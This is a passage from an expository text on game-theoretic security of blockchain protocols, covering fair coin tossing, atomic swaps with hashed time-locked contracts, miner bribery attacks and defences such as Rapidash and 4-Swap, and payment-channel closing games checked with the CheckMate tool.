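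Chung, Guo and colleagues call a protocol maximin fair if an honest player's expected payoff does not noticeably fall even when everyone else colludes. They prove that no protocol achieves this for three or more players when all but one bet on the same side and the colluders can cheat in any way. If the colluders can only quit, a simple protocol works. Ana, who bets on 0, announces a random bit, which becomes the outcome. If she announces nothing, the outcome is 1. But this relies on Ana choosing her bit honestly, since she could cheat by always announcing 0.

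If each side has at least two players, neither maximin fairness nor coalition resistance is possible against coalitions of up to all but one player, even if their only possible deviation is to quit. A protocol can always give a weaker guarantee, which rules out only deviations that benefit every member of the coalition. To achieve this, two players with opposite bets toss a coin by Blum's method, and the result decides everyone's bet. Suppose Ana and Dana bet on 0 and Ben and Chloe on 1, with Ana and Ben chosen to toss. If Ben forfeits, Ana and Dana each gain 1 and he loses 1, so the three of them gain 1 in total. Ben would not forfeit for nothing, but Ana and Dana could pay him under a binding side contract.

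### Replacing cryptography with an ideal

The analysis of the coin toss treats a commitment as an envelope that nobody can open early. A lucky guess can break a real commitment, so we need a reason to believe that the equilibrium survives when cryptography replaces the envelope. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (Psomas, Terzoglou and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual definitions of equilibrium do not guarantee that it does.

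An allowance for negligible gains works when prizes are bounded, but a rare event can matter if the prize is large enough. Suppose it costs one cent to guess a 128-bit key, and a correct guess wins 2¹²⁸ dollars. The expected prize is $1, so each guess gains 99 cents on average. But someone who guessed a million times would almost certainly never win and lose $10,000.

Psomas and colleagues therefore compare strategies by the average payoffs that a player would see over m independent plays. In a pseudo-Nash equilibrium, for every player and every deviation,

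Pr[deviation's average ≥ honest average] − Pr[honest average ≥ deviation's average] ≤ ε.

With m = 1 million in the guessing example, the left side is almost exactly −1, so honesty easily meets the condition. In ordinary games without a security parameter, the definition matches that of the usual Nash equilibrium.

Under their main theorem, a strategy that is a Nash equilibrium in the game with ideal cryptography is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium with real cryptography, so an analyst can study the ideal game and carry the result over. If staying out is one of the moves in the ideal game, the theorem also covers the participation constraint, and honest players would not notice that they did worse by joining. But the test leaves out rare disasters as well as rare prizes, so a player with a negligible chance of an enormous loss may pass it even though her expected payoff is below zero. Rational protocol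 design, a framework that researchers have also applied to Bitcoin, has its own theorem for replacing ideal components with cryptography.

The theorem applies only when the cryptography relies on assumptions about the world, such as the difficulty of a mathematical problem, so it does not cover protocols that are secure only if most participants are honest. The analysis of the game is meant to determine whether participants will be honest, so an ideal version that assumes they will be can make an unstable protocol look like an equilibrium.

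## Swapping coins across two blockchains

When two people trade coins on different blockchains, whoever sends first may get nothing back, as when Ana and Ben exchanged shares of a secret. No single smart contract can hold both sums, because a contract on one blockchain can't move coins on another. An atomic swap uses two linked contracts, designed so that either both pay out or both return the money. TierNolan, a Bitcoin forum user, proposed the method in 2013.

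Suppose Ana has 100 A-coins and Ben has 100 B-coins. Ana values an A-coin at $1 and a B-coin at $1.05, and Ben values them the other way round, so each would gain $5 from a swap. They proceed as follows:

1. Ana picks a long random secret and computes its hash, a short code that anyone can compute from the secret but nobody can feasibly work backwards from.
2. She locks her A-coins in a contract on her blockchain. It pays Ben if he supplies the secret within 48 hours, and otherwise refunds her.
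3. Ben copies the hash and locks his B-coins in a similar contract on his blockchain. It pays Ana if she supplies the secret within 24 hours, and otherwise refunds him.
4. Ana claims the B-coins, which makes the secret public.
5. Ben uses the secret to claim the A-coins.

These are called hashed time-locked contracts, or HTLCs. Ben's contract has the shorter deadline so that he still has a day to claim the A-coins if Ana waits until the last moment.

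### Leaving early

The cost of falling silent depends on when it happens. The payoffs below are in dollars, compared with no swap:

| Who falls silent, and when | Ana | Ben | Coins locked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, before locking anything | 0 | 0 | None |
| Ben, after Ana has locked | 0 | 0 | Ana's, for 48 hours |
| Ana, after both have locked | 0 | 0 | Ana's for 48 hours, Ben's for 24 |
| Ben, after Ana has claimed | +105 | −100 | Ana's, for 48 hours |

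Only the top row describes staying out of the swap. If Ana drops out after both have locked their coins, she also gets zero, but neither can use their coins until the deadlines pass. If Ben drops out after Ana has claimed the B-coins, he loses everything he brought, while she keeps the B-coins and later gets a refund of her own coins.

### Bribing the miners

Ana's claim takes effect only when it enters the blockchain, and the miners who add new blocks choose which transactions go in them. Once she publishes the claim, Ben can read the secret in it and take the A-coins. If the miners leave her claim out until the deadline, he also gets his B-coins back and she gets nothing.

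Tsabary, Yechieli and colleagues (2020), in *MAD-HTLC*, showed that Ben can arrange this cheaply by offering a large fee on his refund, which becomes valid only after the deadline. A miner who includes Ana's claim earns her small fee but gives up the chance of earning his. If the smallest miner finds 1% of all blocks, it will wait as long as 1% of Ben's fee is more than Ana's fee, so Ben's fee needs to be only a little over 100 times Ana's. A longer deadline doesn't raise this price if miners look ahead and know one another's incentives. Tsabary and colleagues found a payment contract in use for which a $2 bribe could have won more than $25,000.

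Their remedy gives Ben a secret of his own, which he must reveal to get a refund. Any miner who sees both secrets can take the whole deposit and some collateral that Ben has posted. If Ben asks for a refund after Ana has published her claim, the miners have no reason to accept his bribe, because they can take everything.

But then a miner can bribe Ben. Wadhwa, Stöter and colleagues call this a reverse bribery attack in *He-HTLC*. Suppose Ben owes Ana $100 and has posted $20 in collateral. If he is honest, he gets back the $20. A miner could instead pay him $21 for his secret and take the $120, for a profit of $99. Ben gains $1 and Ana loses her $100. The penalty doesn't deter Ben and the miner from colluding, because the miner receives the money Ben forfeits. *He-HTLC* therefore destroys part of the forfeited money and makes Ben reveal his secret several blocks before he can collect a refund.

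### Selling a secret with Rapidash

Chung and colleagues developed *Rapidash* at about the same time from similar ideas, and extended it to full swaps. They begin with a simpler problem, in which Ben buys a secret from Ana at a price x. Releasing the secret costs Ana a, and learning it is worth b to Ben. The utilities are:

- Ana: money received − money deposited, minus a if Ben learns the secret;
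- Ben: money received − money deposited, plus b if he learns the secret;
- each miner: money received − money deposited.

A coalition may include Ana or Ben, but not both, and miners with up to a fraction γ of the total mining power. The paper assumes a < x < b, so an honest sale leaves both sides better off than staying out.

Ben deposits the price x and collateral c in a contract that stores the hashes of Ana's secret and of a second secret, which only Ben knows. The contract can end in three ways:

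- On the default path, Ana reveals her secret, and the contract pays her x and returns c to Ben.
- On the refund path, Ana has revealed nothing by a deadline. Ben reveals his own secret to request a refund, and gets back x + c after a further τ blocks.
- On the burn path, anyone who submits both secrets gets a fixed reward, and the contract destroys the rest of the money.

Honest parties use only the default path. The reward for burning must be below x, so that Ana prefers to sell, and below c, so that Ben can't profit by triggering the burn himself. (The paper's theorem prints the second inequality the wrong way round, but the proof uses it in this form.)

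If Ben requests a refund after Ana has revealed her secret, both secrets are public. Any miner outside his coalition who finds one of the next τ blocks will then trigger the burn. His coalition must therefore find all τ blocks itself, which happens with probability at most γ^τ. If it succeeds, Ben saves the price x, and if it fails, he loses the collateral c. Compared with honest play, the attack gains at most

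γ^τ x − (1 − γ^τ) c

on average. This is zero or less exactly when

γ^τ ≤ c / (c + x).

When c = x, the right side is ½. A coalition with 90% of the mining power finds six blocks in a row with probability 0.53 and seven in a row with probability 0.48, so the window must be at least seven blocks. If x and c are both $100, the attack gains about $6 on average with a window of six blocks and loses about $4 with seven. A longer window lets Ben post less collateral. With x still at $100, he needs $269 against the same coalition if the window is three blocks and $14 if it is twenty.

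No window is long enough if every miner joins Ben. Chung and colleagues argue that such a coalition would be unstable, because a small miner could earn more by staying out and triggering the burn. Suppose a miner has 1% of the mining power and would get 1% of the stolen price by joining. If it stays out, it has about a 7% chance of finding at least one block in a window of seven and earning the reward. It therefore prefers to stay out if the reward is more than about 15% of the price. The argument assumes that the coalition can't detect that one miner is missing and that small miners get no more than their proportional share. A plain HTLC offers no reward for exposing the theft, so a coalition of all miners can be stable there.

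### From a sale to a swap

Running one of these contracts on each blockchain does not produce a safe swap, even though each contract is a coalition-resistant equilibrium on its own. Ana can wait until Ben has deposited his B-coins, keep her secret to herself and collect a refund of her A-coins while her miners hold up Ben's refund. She then reveals the secret and takes the B-coins. The secret is now useless to Ben because it only unlocks the A-coins, which Ana has already taken back, whereas in the sale he at least learned something he valued.

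Rapidash deters this by letting miners burn the money on Ana's blockchain once both parties have revealed their refund secrets, even though Ben reveals his on the other blockchain. But that rule alone could hurt an honest Ana. If her deposit arrived late, Ben would reveal his refund secret to get his money back, and she could not then request her own refund without letting miners burn the money.

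Ben therefore has another secret besides his refund secret. He publishes it only once both deposits have arrived on time, and Ana can't claim the B-coins without it. If the deposits are late, he keeps it to himself and can safely authorise her refund before he takes his own. If he has published it and still needs a refund, Ana must have failed to reveal her secret, so he doesn't authorise her refund.

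In the finished protocol, Ana posts collateral on her own blockchain and Ben posts it on both. The collateral condition must hold on each blockchain, where x is the amount swapped there. If Ana attacks on her blockchain, she gets the B-coins whether she wins or loses the race for blocks, so their value cancels out of the comparison with honest play. Winning lets her keep x A-coins and losing costs her c more, so the condition does not depend on the exchange rate.

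Rapidash also protects people from a partner who loses a password or a hardware wallet. A protocol is dropout resilient if, except with negligible probability, an honest party's utility is never below zero when the other party behaves honestly until it drops out. Rapidash needs only a small share of honest miners to meet this definition. If Ana disappears before revealing her secret, Ben collects his refund and then authorises hers. If Ben disappears after Ana has claimed his B-coins, he would lose $100 in a plain swap. In Rapidash he still receives the A-coins, because Ana can recover her collateral only by completing the swap on her blockchain, which also pays him.

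### The assumption that both sides gain

Each party's utility is the value it puts on the coins it receives from the contracts, minus the value it puts on the coins it deposits. In an honest swap the collateral cancels out, so Ana's utility is the value to her of Ben's coins minus the value to her of her own, or $5 in the example. Chung and colleagues assume that this difference is above zero for both parties, which is the participation constraint with a strict inequality. They state this assumption alongside the utility functions, as a reason for the parties to trade, and do not include it in the definition of a coalition-resistant equilibrium.

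The fairness proof needs this assumption. Many deviations end in a refund and are worth at most zero, and the proof rules them out because honest play is worth more. If Ana valued a B-coin at only 95 cents, an honest swap would be worth −$5 to her. She could deposit her coins, fall silent and get zero, so honesty would no longer be an equilibrium. No change to the contracts could avoid this as long as she can fall silent without penalty. As the deposit example showed, when doing nothing is worth zero, honest play can be an equilibrium only if it is worth at least about zero.

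In a remark after the proof, labelled E.6, Chung and colleagues explain what survives without the assumption. The proof bounds every deviation by Ana or Ben in one of two ways. Either the coalition gets at most zero, because it has not obtained the other party's coins, or it gets at most what an honest swap would have given it. In both cases, up to a negligible amount,

u(deviate) ≤ max(u(honest), 0).

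If an honest swap is worth $5 to Ana, no deviation earns her more than $5. If it is worth −$5, her best deviation earns her zero, the same as never starting.

The remark's claim that this protocol "still disincentivizes strategic parties from deviating" is too strong. If Ana has joined a swap worth −$5 to her, she gains $5 by dropping out. That deviation is profitable compared with honest play, but not compared with a payoff of zero. The bound guarantees only that nobody can profit by joining a bad swap in order to attack it.

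A coalition made up only of miners earns exactly zero from honest play, because its members have no coins in the swap and the model ignores transaction fees. They could profit only from the reward for a burn, but when Ana and Ben are honest, the miners would have to guess a secret to get it. The participation constraint is therefore only just met. This could matter in practice because the deterrent relies on miners to watch for published secrets, and they earn nothing from watching as long as the deterrent works. Even a small expense would make watching unprofitable. Tsabary and colleagues observed in 2020 that Bitcoin's standard software made only a basic effort to choose the most profitable transactions, though they also showed that miners could easily improve the software.

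Maurice Herlihy's 2018 model of swaps among many parties needs a similar assumption. In *On HTLC-Based Protocols for Multi-Party Cross-Chain Swaps*, Clark, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) require every party to prefer the completed deal to no deal, because a party that didn't would "have no incentive to participate in the protocol".

### A free option when prices move

Rapidash treats the value of each coin as fixed, but a swap can take hours, and cryptocurrency prices can change a lot in that time. Both parties may expect to gain when they agree to swap, but one may expect to lose by the time it has to act. If that party can still leave at no cost, it holds a free option.

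An American call option is the right to buy something at a fixed price at any time before a deadline. Buyers normally pay a premium for it. Han, Lin and Yu (2019), in *On the optionality and fairness of Atomic Swaps*, prove that an atomic swap is equivalent to an American call option without the premium. The party who holds the secret can wait to see how prices move before deciding whether to complete the swap.

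Suppose that after Ana and Ben have locked their coins, the price of a B-coin rises or falls by 20 cents, with equal probability, before Ana has to reveal her secret:

| Price of a B-coin | Ana, if the swap goes through | Ben, if the swap goes through | Ana's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 20 cents | +$25 | −$15 | Complete |
| Falls by 20 cents | −$15 | +$25 | Leave |

If both were bound to complete the swap, each would gain $5 on average. Because Ana can leave, she instead gains $12.50 on average and Ben loses $7.50, so Ben's participation constraint fails. If he foresees this, he will stay out, even though both would gain from an immediate swap at today's prices.

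Ana could pay Ben in advance for the option. A payment between $7.50 and $12.50 would make both willing to take part, but the swap would still fail half the time, and their combined gain would be $5 instead of $10. Alternatively, she could agree to pay a penalty if she leaves. A penalty above $15 would make her complete the swap at either price, and each would again gain $5 on average. A penalty of $10 would not be enough, because she would still leave when the price fell and Ben would still lose $2.50 on average.

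Xu, Ackerer and Dubovitskaya (2020), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cross-Chain Atomic Swaps with HTLCs*, study a plain swap in which the price changes continuously. They point out that Ben has an option too, because he can watch the price after Ana locks her coins and before he locks his own. Each party's utility is the value of the coins it ends up with, discounted for the wait. If the swap succeeds, this value is higher by a "success premium", which reflects how much the party wants the other coin or cares about its reputation.

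Their main example has a success premium of 30%, price volatility of 10% an hour, and parties so impatient that each hour's delay costs them 1% of the value. A B-coin starts at a price of 2 A-coins. Working backwards from the end gives each party's best choices:

- After Ana reveals the secret, about eight hours in, Ben always claims his coins, because he would otherwise get nothing.
- At hour seven, Ana reveals the secret only if the B-coin's price is above about 74% of the agreed rate.
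- At hour three, Ben locks his coins only if the price is within a middle range. If it is too high, he prefers to keep his B-coin, and if it is too low, he expects Ana to leave.
- At the start, Ana locks her coins only if the agreed rate is between about 1.5 and 2.5 A-coins for each B-coin.

Ana starts the swap only if she expects it to be worth more to her than keeping her A-coins. Xu and colleagues calculate whether this participation constraint holds instead of assuming that it does. If either party's success premium is too small, Ana never starts.

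The model can also be used to calculate what each party loses if Ben drops out. If he leaves at hour three, he loses nothing because he has not locked his coins. Ana has to wait until hour fourteen for her refund, which at her impatience of 1% an hour is worth about 13% less to her than if she had never started. That rate is extreme, so the percentages are only illustrative, but Ana would still lose more than Ben at a lower rate.

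Higher volatility lowers the best success rate the parties can achieve in the model. This fits what users of the trading platform Bisq told Xu and colleagues, which was that 3% to 5% of trades there failed and went to arbitration, and that more did so in volatile periods.

In an extension of the model, each party posts collateral and forfeits it to the other by leaving the swap. With collateral of half an A-coin and an agreed rate of 2, the price below which Ana leaves falls from about 1.48 to 1.10, so the swap can still go through after larger price movements. But the scheme needs a trusted service that can observe both blockchains and distribute the collateral, and Xu and colleagues knew of no such service.

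### Making the leaver pay

Griefing means leaving a swap after the other party has locked its coins, which forces that party to wait for a refund. *4-Swap* (Singh, Ribeiro and Mandal, 2025) notes that Rapidash doesn't prevent this. In Rapidash, a party loses its collateral for theft but gets it back if it merely stops responding.

Two earlier designs made a party who left the swap pay a premium. Xue and Herlihy's hedged swap of 2021 required separate deposits for the premiums, which raised the number of transactions from four to six. The separate deposits also created a new opportunity for griefing, since one party could leave after the other had deposited only its premium. A design by Nadahalli and colleagues combined one of the premiums with the coins being swapped and needed five transactions. 4-Swap combines both premiums with the coins, so it needs only four.

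In 4-Swap, Ben holds the secret and claims first, so he has the option that Ana had in the earlier example. The contract on Ana's blockchain holds her coins and Ben's premium, and the one on Ben's blockchain holds his coins and Ana's premium. If the swap goes through, each party gets back its premium and receives the coins it claims. If Ben leaves after both contracts are in place, each party takes back its own coins and keeps the other's premium. Ben's premium must therefore be larger than Ana's. With premiums of $26 for Ben and $10 for Ana, he loses a net $16 by leaving, which is just enough to make him complete a swap that has become worth −$15 to him.

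Ana's penalty can be much larger. If she goes offline after locking her coins but before Ben locks his, he can claim her coins after a waiting period, and she loses all $100. She could prevent this by taking an early refund, but she has to be online to do so. In Rapidash, she would have lost only time by going offline at the same point. A protocol can't distinguish leaving deliberately from losing a connection, so a penalty that deters griefing also falls on honest people who disconnect by accident.

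As in the deposit example, an equilibrium among people who would be fined for silence is little evidence that joining is worthwhile. Singh and colleagues avoid this problem by including the choice to stay out in their game. Ana first decides whether to send Ben the signed transaction that locks her coins. If she doesn't, the game ends and nobody's coins are affected. They also assume that each party prefers the other's coins and that the premiums are large enough to cover price fluctuations. If the swap became worth −$20 to Ben, he would do better to quit and pay the $16 penalty.

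To deter bribery, 4-Swap borrows MAD-HTLC's method of letting miners take all the locked money when someone publishes conflicting claims. It therefore doesn't protect against bribes from miners to users, which Singh and colleagues say would require more transactions. They compare five designs by whether they protect against griefing and against bribes in either direction:

| Design | Transactions (worst case) | Protects against |
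|---|---|---|
| Plain HTLC swap | 4 | None of these |
| 4-Swap | 4 | Griefing, and users who bribe miners |
| Nadahalli and colleagues' design | 5 | Griefing only |
| Hedged swap | 6 | Griefing only |
| Rapidash | 6 | Bribes in both directions, but not griefing |

### Opponents paid from outside

A coalition-resistant equilibrium protects Ana only if Ben wants to make money from the swap. In *Fairness in the Wild*, Chung and colleagues give the example of a trader who needs a swap to succeed in order to keep her position on an exchange. A rival, Eve, would profit if it failed, so she pays the trader's partner to make the swap fail.

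Rapidash is vulnerable to even a small bribe of this kind. Suppose Ana is selling Ben a secret, the price and the collateral are each $100, and the reward for a burn is $60. Ana withholds her secret until Ben reveals his own to request a refund, and then submits both. She gets $60 instead of $100, so she gains if an outsider pays her more than $40 to do this. Ben learns the secret but has paid $200 for it. If it is worth $105 to him, he loses $95 by taking part honestly. Dropout resilience doesn't help him because Ana hasn't dropped out.

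The strongest protection would be maximin fairness, which, as in the coin toss, protects honest players whatever the others do. Work on payment channels uses a similar requirement, called weak immunity. Chung and colleagues don't know how to achieve maximin fairness for atomic swaps when miners may collude with users. They propose a weaker condition, bounded maximin fairness, which assumes that outside rewards are at most a known amount E. If the opponents control at most a fraction α of the mining power, then, except with negligible probability,

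u(honest party) ≥ 0

for every strategy the opponents might use that is not "blatantly irrational". A strategy is blatantly irrational if someone could efficiently find another that earns the opponents strictly more, with outside rewards included. It might seem simpler to assume that opponents choose their best strategy. But outside rewards can depend on the blockchain in arbitrarily complicated ways, so finding the best strategy may be computationally infeasible.

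To meet this condition, Chung and colleagues changed the contracts so that an honest party's message never sets off a burn. In Rapidash, Ben could publish his refund secret before making his deposit, and a miner could then burn the money as soon as an honest Ana revealed hers. The new contracts add a burn path that makes it costly to reveal certain secrets too early, so an opponent who is about to set off a burn would always do better to stop sending messages. That alternative is easy to find, so setting off the burn counts as blatantly irrational.

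The burn must also cost more than any bribe could repay, so both parties post collateral on both blockchains. On her own blockchain, Ana's collateral c must satisfy

(1 − α) c > (value of Ben's coins) + α × (value of her own coins) + E,

with everything valued as she values it. The left side is the collateral multiplied by the lowest probability that an honest miner finds the next block. With α = 0.5 and outside rewards of up to $1,000, she needs more than $2,310 on her blockchain and, by the corresponding condition, $2,305 on Ben's. If α is 0.9, she needs almost $12,000 on each.

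The protocol remains a coalition-resistant equilibrium when there are no outside rewards, provided that the collateral also meets the earlier condition and both sides gain from the swap. It is also dropout resilient. But its utility functions leave out the cost of locking up money. At 5% annual interest, locking up $4,615 in collateral costs Ana about 63 cents a day. An honest swap takes only a few blocks, so she would normally lose very little interest. But if Ben stalled for eight days, the lost interest would cancel out her $5 gain, and if the swap then failed, she would be about $5 worse off than if she had stayed out.

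## Closing a payment channel

People who often pay each other can avoid most blockchain fees by opening a payment channel. They lock money in a shared account and then exchange signed messages that change each party's share of it. Only opening and closing the channel require blockchain transactions. The best-known network of such channels is Bitcoin's Lightning Network.

Suppose Ana and Ben each put $5 into a channel. Each holds a closing transaction that the other has already signed and that pays out the current balance. After every payment they sign new ones, and each gives the other a secret that revokes the old one. They can then close the channel in three ways:

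- They sign a final division together, and both get their money at once.
- One of them posts the latest closing transaction alone. That party has to wait for an agreed period, while the other gets paid immediately.
- One of them posts an old transaction from a time when their balance was higher. During the waiting period, the other can use the revocation secret to take everything in the channel, but must pay a transaction fee f to do so.

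Rain, Avarikioti and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Game-Theoretic Security Analysis of Off-Chain Protocols*, model closing as a game. A party's utility is the money it receives minus its latest balance, plus a small benefit α from unlocking its money, minus a small cost ε if it has to wait. Let a and b be the latest balances of Ana and Ben, and let d be the extra amount that an old transaction would pay Ana. With her utility first, the main branches are:

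- Ana closes alone with the latest balance: (α − ε, α)
- Ana proposes a fair joint closing
  - Ben signs: (α, α)
  - Ben ignores her, and she closes alone: (α − ε, α)
- Ana posts an old balance
  - Ben does nothing: (d + α − ε, −d + α)
  - Ben takes everything: (−a, a − f + α)

If neither party ever closes the channel, the money stays locked and their payoffs are (−a, −b). In the full game, Ben can also move first, and either party can propose an unfair division or a further payment.

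### Three properties

Rain and colleagues call honest behaviour secure if it has three properties:

- **Weak immunity:** an honest party's utility is at least zero, whatever the others do.
- **Collusion resilience:** no group smaller than the whole can raise its total utility by deviating while everyone else is honest.
- **Practicality:** at every point in the game, including points that honest play never reaches, nobody can gain by changing only their own plan from there on.

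Collusion resilience is a coalition-resistant equilibrium without the allowance for negligible gains. A strong Nash equilibrium rules out only deviations that benefit every member of the coalition. Rain and colleagues chose collusion resilience instead because colluders can compensate a member who loses, as in the coin toss.

Weak immunity is an ex post participation constraint with an outside option worth zero. It is stricter than the ex post constraint in an auction because it must hold even if the other parties break the rules out of malice. Dropout resilience protects an honest party only if the other party stops responding. Under t-immunity, the benchmark for an honest party's payoff is what it would receive if everyone followed the protocol, rather than zero.

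In the closing game, a payoff of zero means that a party gets back the value of its latest balance. Ana can no longer stay out of the channel, so the constraint requires that she can get back what she owns. It doesn't cover the decision to open the channel, because the model leaves out the opening fee.

A simpler model by Zappalà and colleagues, in which Ana and Ben choose at the same time, shows how weak immunity differs from an equilibrium condition:

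| Ana's choice | Ben closes alone | Ben signs a joint closing | Ben does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close alone | ½, ½ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Sign a joint closing | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| Do nothing | 1, 0 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

Closing alone is weakly immune because a party who does so never gets a negative payoff. But if both parties plan to close alone, either can raise their payoff from ½ to 1 by signing instead, so this is not an equilibrium. If both sign, neither can gain by switching, but signing is not weakly immune because a party who signs gets −1 if the other does nothing.

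### When the other party is silent

Ana loses 1 because she has only one move in this model. In Rain and colleagues' full game, she can close the channel alone after Ben ignores her proposal, which gives her α − ε. They assume that the benefit of getting the money out, α, is greater than the loss from waiting, ε, so an honest party facing a silent one ends slightly above zero.

*CheckMate* (Brugger, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) uses a simplified tree that ends as soon as Ben ignores the proposal. Ana's payoff is then −a, so joint closing is not weakly immune. The result for the same protocol therefore depends on whether the model includes a second move for Ana.

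Both papers treat α and ε as infinitesimals, which are positive but smaller than any amount of money. Fees count as real money. Brugger and colleagues also define weaker immunity, which requires only that an honest party lose no real money. Having to wait for a refund doesn't violate this condition, but having to pay a fee without compensation does.

Treating delay as infinitesimal simplifies the analysis, but it assumes that even a one-cent gain outweighs any wait, although money earns no interest while it is locked. Rain and colleagues acknowledge that the ordering of these small terms matters. For example, if Ben would lose more by waiting than by accepting an unfair division, he would do better to accept it.

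### When honest closing fails

If both balances are at least f and the parties make no further payments while closing, both honest ways of closing have all three properties. Closing alone is practical even though Ana would get slightly more from a joint closing, because Ben gets α whether he signs or not and she can't count on his signature.

If further payments are possible during closing, closing alone is no longer practical, because Ana can always expect slightly more from negotiating. Joint closing can still have all three properties, except in one odd case. Suppose Ana proposes a division that cheats Ben of $1, and they then agree that Ben will pay her exactly $1. Her proposal is now fair, and both can gain slightly by signing it.

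The more serious failures occur when a balance is smaller than the fee. In an example from Rain and colleagues, f is $2 and Ana's balance falls from $5 to $3, then to $1.80 and finally to $1. The table shows what happens if she posts the previous balance at each stage, ignoring infinitesimals:

| Latest balances (Ana, Ben) | Ben's result if he takes everything | Ben's result if he does nothing | Ana's result if Ben responds optimally |
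|---|---|---|---|
| $3, $7 | +$1.00 | −$2.00 | −$3.00 |
| $1.80, $8.20 | −$0.20 | −$1.20 | −$1.80 |
| $1, $9 | −$1.00 | −$0.80 | +$0.80 |

At the second stage, honest closing is still practical because cheating would cost Ana $1.80. But weak immunity fails, since a spiteful Ana could give up $1.80 to make an honest Ben lose 20 cents.

At the third stage, Ben loses less by letting Ana cheat than by punishing her, so she gains 80 cents and practicality fails too. Collusion resilience still holds because, with only two parties, it requires only an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and Ben's plan to punish any cheating would deter Ana if she believed it. Practicality rules out this threat because carrying it out would cost Ben 20 cents more than doing nothing. Rain and colleagues conclude that a rational party should never let the other's balance fall below the fee.

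### Payments through intermediaries

Ana can also pay someone she has no channel with. Suppose she sends Ben $100 through Chloe, Dana and Eli, who each charge $1. Ben picks a secret and sends Ana its hash. Ana locks $103 for Chloe, Chloe locks $102 for Dana, Dana locks $101 for Eli, and Eli locks $100 for Ben. Each lock is an HTLC, as in a coin swap, and the same secret opens all of them. When Ben claims his $100, Eli learns the secret and uses it to claim $101 from Dana. Dana then claims $102 from Chloe in the same way, and Chloe claims $103 from Ana.

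Honest routing is not collusion resilient. Eli can send the secret directly to Chloe, who claims $103 from Ana. Dana never learns the secret, so her contracts expire. Chloe and Eli together earn $3 instead of $2, while Dana locks up her money and earns nothing. This is called the wormhole attack.

Weak immunity fails too, because Chloe can grief Ana, as in a coin swap, by ignoring the payment after Ana has locked her money. Ana gets the money back when the deadline passes, but her utility is −ε.

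A protocol called Fulgor prevents the wormhole attack by giving each contract a different secret. Ana gives each intermediary one piece, and without Dana's piece, Chloe can't work out the secret for Ana's contract from what Eli knows. But Ana still has to wait for a refund if Chloe ignores her, so Fulgor does not prevent griefing.

### Automating the check

The full closing game has only 221 nodes but about 16 trillion combinations of strategies. Brugger and colleagues built CheckMate to analyse such games automatically. The user supplies the game tree, the honest path and any assumptions about the payoffs. The payoffs can be symbols such as a and f instead of numbers.

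CheckMate represents each possible move by a variable that is true if the player plans to make it. It then uses a solver to find a plan that includes exactly one move at each node, follows the honest path and satisfies the chosen property for all permitted payoffs. If the right plan depends on, say, whether a is larger than f, CheckMate splits the problem into cases.

When no plan works, the tool can report who loses or gains and through which moves. It can also find the weakest extra assumption that would make the property hold. In the simplified closing tree, for example, closing alone is weakly immune if α ≥ ε and a ≥ f.

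Rain, Brugger and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling CheckMate for Game-Theoretic Security*, rewrote the tool and tested it on 15 games, five of them based on blockchain protocols. These are some of the running times, in seconds:

| Game | Players | Nodes | Prototype | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction | 4 | 92 | 1.72 | 0.11 |
| Closing | 2 | 221 | 9.60 | 0.34 |
| Three-player routing | 3 | 21,688 | 242.54 | 6.83 |
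| Unlocking phase of routing | 5 | 36,113 | 478.58 | 10.85 |
| Tic-tac-toe, without symmetric positions | 2 | 58,748 | 254.87 | 107.84 |
| Tic-tac-toe, full | 2 | 549,946 | Over an hour | Over an hour |

In the unlocking game, honest play is practical and meets weaker immunity, but the wormhole attack breaks collusion resilience. CheckMate found that no restriction on the payoffs would make the game secure, so designers would have to change the protocol. The auction meets weaker immunity but fails weak immunity because the model gives losing bidders a payoff slightly below zero, whereas in Myerson's auctions losing is worth exactly as much as staying out.

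In *Divide and Conquer*, Bocevska, Petković Komel and colleagues (2025) analyse a game piece by piece, so they can handle game trees with millions of nodes. Bocevska (2025) points out in a thesis that existing tools leave out events that no player controls, such as changes in exchange rates. Such a tool would miss the free option in a coin swap.

### Running several protocols together

A proof about one channel may not hold if the channel's owner also uses others. *A Composable Game-Theoretic Framework for Blockchains* (Avarikioti, Fuchsbauer et al., 2025) proves that two incentive-compatible protocols remain so together if each participant's utility is the sum of their utilities from the two protocols and nothing that happens in the first affects how the second begins. A coalition that gained by deviating across both would then have to gain in at least one, which contradicts the assumption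 that each is incentive compatible.

The framework also assumes that miners have a single optimal response to any set of transactions, which Avarikioti and colleagues call a strong assumption. In the framework, participants can't adjust their plans based on what the blockchain has recorded.

Routed payments violate the second condition, because a secret revealed in one channel unlocks money in another. Suppose Ana pays Ben through Chloe while secretly working with him. Chloe has 288 blocks to claim Ana's money, and Ben has 144 blocks to claim Chloe's. Chloe will spend up to 1/60 of the payment on fees to get her claim through, and Ben will spend up to 1/3. In the model, 2% of mining power belongs to small miners who always take the best immediate fee, and two large miners share the rest equally.

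Under these assumptions, Chloe's claim becomes vulnerable to delay by bribery at block 118, and Ben's at block 124. Ben therefore waits until block 119 to reveal the secret. Chloe has to pay him because he could still enforce his claim, but Ana has a chance of blocking Chloe's claim with a bribe. Chloe can lose the whole payment even though her deadline is twice as long as Ben's.

The small miners make longer deadlines useful. In Tsabary and colleagues' analysis, all miners look ahead, so a longer deadline doesn't help. If small miners hold 2% of mining power, a 144-block deadline withstands bribes of up to about 36 times the fee on the honest claim. If they hold 0.5%, it withstands bribes of only about 4 times the fee.

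Avarikioti and colleagues define incentive compatibility only in terms of what people do "once they choose to participate". They note that a protocol that destroys half of everyone's funds could therefore still be incentive compatible. Their theorem doesn't show whether joining is better than staying out.

If utilities add up, however, a similar argument covers participation. If honest play in each protocol is worth at least zero, so is honest play in both. But honest play in both can be worth at least zero even when honest play in one of them is not. For example, a channel that costs Ana $2 in fees may still be worth opening if it gives her access to a trade worth $5. When one protocol gives access to another, the participation constraint has to apply to the two together.

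## Mining Bitcoin and attacking it for profit

Coin swaps and payment channels rely on miners to record transactions, and miners work for money. A miner gathers transactions into a block and tries to solve a puzzle by guessing. Each guess costs c in electricity and succeeds with a tiny probability p. A success earns a block reward worth R, so the average profit per guess is pR − c. A miner can switch off the machines and earn zero, so the participation constraint is pR ≥ c.

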